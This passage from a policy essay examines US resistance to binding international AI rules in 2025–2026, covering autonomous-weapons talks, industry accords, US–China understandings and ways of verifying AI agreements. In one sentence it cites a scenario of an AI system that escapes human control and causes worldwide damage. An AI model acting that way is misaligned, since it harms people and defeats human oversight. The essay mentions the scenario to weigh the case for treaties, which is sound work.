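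The 2026 resolution had no power to start negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Its review conference, held every five years, was due to consider the matter in Geneva in November. In early October, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding text. The Red Cross wanted a binding text within a year.

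When the conference ended on November 21, 95 of the 128 members had supported a treaty, according to Clubic. The members settled for giving a group of experts two more years to draft an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) saw it as only another delay.

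Russia did the most to obstruct the conference. According to RBC-Ukraine, it held up the agenda on the first day, and diplomats told the Guardian that it deliberately dragged out the discussions while the American delegation looked for a consensus. The United States still opposed a binding treaty, and RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany as opponents too. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists France and Germany among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

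American diplomats had also tried to weaken the draft. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours editing the experts' text at a meeting in September. They removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike.

### What the United States has accepted

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord gives other governments no say and places no limits on what the American government does with AI.

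After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. A warning through the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other, but the channel does not restrict what either country may build.

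Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a more substantial understanding on November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

No written statement from the meetings contains this understanding, according to VOA. The declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin in Shenzhen does not mention AI. Bessent's wording also varies. He first referred to "any military decisions" but later in the interview said "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

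These versions could lead to very different conduct. Suppose a general orders an attack and sends a hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies the narrower version because a human launched it. Whether it satisfies the broader one depends on whether each drone's choice of target counts as a military decision, and on what being "involved" requires. Neither version provides for anyone to check compliance. American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the discussion with Xi, according to RBC-Ukraine, but still did not support a binding treaty.

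Trump seems willing to go somewhat further. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Trump has not published any proposed rules.

### The administration's reasons

Officials argue first that Americans should make their own laws. Kratsios told the Security Council that elected representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", and urged other governments to do the same for their citizens. This is the new sovereigntists' argument about accountability, and it is a good reason not to give a UN agency power over American companies. The argument would be stronger if the administration wanted binding rules at home. Its executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful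 models before release, but the order makes this voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement.

The administration also distrusts the people who would write global standards. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, criticizes "burdensome regulations" and "vague 'codes of conduct'". It also accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That concern is reasonable, since an authoritarian government could use a standards body to legitimize its own practices. But staying away gives China more influence over the standards, which is Spiro's old objection to countries that refuse to take part.

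The third reason is competition. Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argues that AI-enabled attacks come from Chinese models and that American companies provide the best defense by staying ahead. If he is right, an agreement that slowed American companies without reliably slowing Chinese ones would make the United States less safe. This argument applies to limits on developing AI but not to the understanding on military decisions, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition".

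In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he said it was discussing with other governments how to coordinate against cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure.

American diplomats have long argued that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. The Red Cross agrees that existing law applies but doubts that commanders can obey it if they cannot predict what the weapon will do.

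### From Biden to Trump

American opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons began before Trump's second term. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, the Biden administration proposed a non-binding code of conduct. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) names the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the countries mainly responsible for preventing treaty negotiations. Trump's October 2026 proposal was also for a non-binding instrument, with a longer timetable.

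Both presidents also relied on promises from AI companies. In July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments by seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to test their systems before release and share information about risks. Biden later went further than Trump by ordering developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the American government, though the order gave no role to any foreign body. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

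The two presidents differed most in how they treated voluntary international texts. Biden's diplomats drafted them and recruited other governments to support them, whereas Trump's diplomats refused to sign the Paris statement and voted against the scientific panel. Biden also signed a binding convention, but only after his negotiators had won wide exemptions, and he did not ratify it.

Both presidents were more willing to deal with China directly. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding covered much less than the one Bessent described two years later, but the White House published it in writing.

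## Whether the treaty record predicts conduct with AI

American policy on AI since 2023 closely resembles older American policy on courts and treaties, but the resemblance over these three years could have several causes. The older record is useful for predicting AI policy only if the conditions that led the United States to reject international judges but accept some international inspectors also apply to AI.

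### Reasons to expect the same conduct

The United States let Soviet inspectors in when the Soviet Union could destroy it and would admit Americans in return. A decisive lead in AI would weaken that bargain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that consider pausing work on the most advanced AI. In the model, an agreement can hold only if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter secret work is no greater than what either country gains from cooperating. The smaller gain therefore sets the limit, and a runaway leader might gain too little to justify even a light inspection burden.

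One close test is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1946 its representative at the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, with inspectors and penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The United States thus offered to accept outside control while it was dominant, which a simple theory of power would not predict, but it would have kept its advantage until the controls on everyone else were working.

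AI may also be harder than nuclear weapons to inspect without exposing secrets. New START inspectors could count covered warheads while learning little about their design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently. Researchers have no comparable, generally accepted way to tell in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) argues that inspectors would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which competing governments and companies are very unlikely to grant.

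*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) identifies concerns about secrecy and cheating as reasons the United States rejected biological weapons inspections. Better inspection methods could overcome American reluctance over AI if it rests on the same concerns, but not if officials object to being inspected at all.

Some statements suggest that the treaty record does predict conduct with AI. Trump and his science adviser have rejected "globalist" control of AI in much the same words that Rubio used against the ICC. On January 7, 2026, the day he ordered the withdrawal from 66 international bodies, Trump told the New York Times that only one thing could limit his global power: "My own morality. My own mind." He added, "I don't need international law," according to Good Morning America's *Trump says his 'own morality' is limit to his global power* (2026). Asked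 whether his administration had to obey international law, he replied "I do", but said it depended on the definition, GDN Online reports. He was talking about military power, and a later president may think differently. But one president's opinion matters a great deal, because a president acting alone can refuse or leave an agreement.

The administration has also kept its freedom of action toward friendly countries. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) finds that Washington offers partners American AI systems they can run under their own rules, but does not guarantee continued access. A few months later, the administration told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Cameron Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*). The cutoff has since ended. Because the government keeps this much discretion over selling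 AI to allies, it seems unlikely to accept limits on its own use of AI.

This attitude predates the current administration. During Trump's first term, Saslow's *American Tech-ceptionalism* described a policy of taking leading roles in international standards bodies so that the standards would suit American interests.

### Reasons to expect something different

Some dangers from AI would reach Americans no matter how far ahead the United States was in developing it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, imagine a carelessly developed system that helps terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or one that escapes human control and causes damage worldwide. American restraint alone would not stop another country from building such a system. The United States would need other countries to accept limits, and they would probably want it to accept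 the same ones. It was in a similar position when it joined the Montreal Protocol, because other countries' chemicals were also damaging the ozone layer that protected Americans.

In January 2025, McBride and Thierer doubted the danger, citing research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Models have become far more capable since then, and even the Trump administration now asks developers for early access to the most powerful ones.

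Baker and colleagues add that a severe shock can bring rivals together quickly, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11. But September 11 also supports the opposite conclusion, because the attacks led the Bush administration to loosen the limits treaties placed on it.

The United States may never gain a decisive lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Followers catch up partly by learning from the leader, and Gan shows that this makes a pause less risky for the leader than it looks. As a follower approaches a leader that has paused, it has less left to learn and slows down, so the leader stays ahead for longer than one would expect from the original gap.

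Allies also have some leverage. By January 2026 Chavez had counted nearly 130 government-backed projects to build national AI capacity in more than 50 countries, up from roughly 40 in 2024. Many of these governments want protection against changes in American policy, so American companies could lose customers if the United States acts unreliably. This supports Koh's argument about the disadvantages of exemptions, but the leverage is modest. India has one of the most ambitious programs and still relies on American chips.

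Leading developers have also asked for coordination. Finke reports that at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favored slower AI development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Industry support could matter in the Senate, as it did for the Kigali Amendment, but an AI company that slows down may lose business unless its competitors slow down too.

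Congress could also limit American AI without a treaty, as it limited interrogators to the methods in the Army manual. Kerry wants a law requiring review of the most powerful models and cites polls in which large majorities of Americans supported regulating AI. A precise statute might restrain the government better than a vague treaty. But passing one would not mean accepting outside limits, because other countries could not enforce it or check whether an American intelligence agency obeyed it.

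### The case for leading without a treaty

Some writers think that limits on the United States would make the world less safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an AI treaty would be unstable because a country that broke it could quickly gain a decisive advantage. He preferred a comfortable American lead, which would let the United States slow down to solve safety problems and still stay ahead. Once it was clearly winning, it would offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they accepted rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

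Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would gain a lead, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, then share the benefits with countries that stopped competing with it. By September 2026 he was putting more weight on coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

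McBride and Thierer welcome dialogue on safety but oppose any binding limit. They expect authoritarian governments to cheat, which would leave only countries like the United States bound. The secret Soviet biological weapons program supports their prediction, but the treaty it violated had no inspections.

The case for a democratic lead depends on the leader using it with restraint. A seven-month lead leaves little time for caution, and American institutions took years to end the CIA's interrogation program. Aschenbrenner's plan would also repeat the pattern of exemptionalism, because the United States would set rules for its rivals that nobody could make it follow.

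### Lessons from arms control

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest widely used inspection system for each kind of agreement had no known major failure. Weaker early systems failed. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb in buildings next to the nuclear facilities they had been visiting.

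Baker draws "qualified optimism" from this record. Developers train the most advanced AI on thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to track than software or data. Governments could therefore build features into the chips that record how much work the chips do, and send inspectors to check for tampering. If engineers first develop affordable methods that protect secrets, he thinks the remaining difficulties would resemble ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. He advises governments to begin with a limited system. Nuclear inspections started with research reactors and spread to other facilities as governments got used to them.

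*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that AI chips resemble nuclear material in useful ways, since both are expensive, countable and made by a concentrated supply chain. But Baker points out that enriching uranium for weapons scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, whereas AI leaves no such trace.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect violations and sorts them by whose cooperation they require. A government can use satellites to look for heat from hidden data centers, or track electricity use and chip imports, without the other country's permission, but it needs permission to inspect a data center, a chip factory or an AI company. Other methods, such as chips that report their own location, need the cooperation of manufacturers.

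Much of the verification technology is unfinished. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, devices that monitor data traffic between chips, and interviews with staff. The interviews and protections for whistleblowers could start soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers improve them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often make up for immature technology. Relying on inspections would require the United States to open more of its sites early on, when other governments would have the least experience protecting what inspectors saw.

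This research is mainly about whether countries could check one another. Baker says that negotiations could fail for other reasons. Better technology would not address the American objection to outside authority.

### Two hypothetical agreements

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of their largest computing sites. Each country declares how many advanced chips each of its large sites holds, and may inspect ten of the other's sites a year at short notice. Inspectors count the chips and compare the total with the site's electricity use, while screens hide anything the host considers sensitive. A joint commission discusses disputes.

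*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a much more ambitious draft with a similar core. The United States and China would each run their own checks and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, a term borrowed from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The draft also copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for inspecting suspicious sites.

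Suppose instead that governments write a treaty for all countries. It bans dangerous uses of AI and lets any member sue another before an independent court.

| Test | US–China inspections | Universal treaty with a court |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each country inspects the other equally | Equal duties, but most members have little advanced AI to limit |
| Outside judgment | None, since neither country can outvote the other | Judges can rule that the United States broke the treaty |
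| Exemptions | China can close the same kinds of site as the United States | The United States would probably seek a national security exclusion and a reservation against the court |
| Senate | Two-thirds, or simple majorities in both houses if Congress passes it as a law | Probably two-thirds, with sovereigntists opposed |
| Exit | A short notice period | Difficult if the text has no withdrawal clause |

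The record favors the inspection agreement on every test, but exemptions would be a serious problem. If the United States excluded military and intelligence sites, China would exclude its own, and each could then move forbidden work to the excluded sites. The exclusion in the IAEA agreements carried no such risk, because the United States was not inspecting anyone in return. Counting chips would also reveal little about how either government used AI, so the agreement would limit capacity but leave most conduct unrestricted.

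Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, because builders have completed a large data center in about that time and members need to be able to respond if a country outside the agreement catches up. New START required three months' notice. An easy exit would help an American president accept the agreement but give China less reason to rely on the American promise. Chinese negotiators could point to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment that the United States left in 2018. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran was still complying at first, according to IAEA reports, and reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

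Leaving the universal treaty might be much harder. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country cannot withdraw from a treaty with no provision on withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. The difficulty of leaving would reassure other governments but alarm senators. If the Senate approved the treaty at all, it would probably exempt the United States from the court, as it did with the Genocide Convention, leaving the country bound by rules that no outsider could enforce against it.

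Even the inspection agreement might not last. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner and its rival has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation holds for just under 19 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but it suggests that negotiators would have to tighten inspections often, and Washington could walk away each time.

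These comparisons rest on few cases. The United States has opened its nuclear forces to extensive inspections by a rival under only three treaties, all with Moscow. It has refused treaties on subjects from landmines to children's rights, but some of those refusals had a common cause, such as the same hostile committee chairman, so they are not independent evidence. Diplomats may also avoid drafting agreements they expect Washington to reject, which would leave some refusals out of the record. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. AI has caused no disaster on that scale, and American refusals today may be a poor guide to what the country would accept after one.
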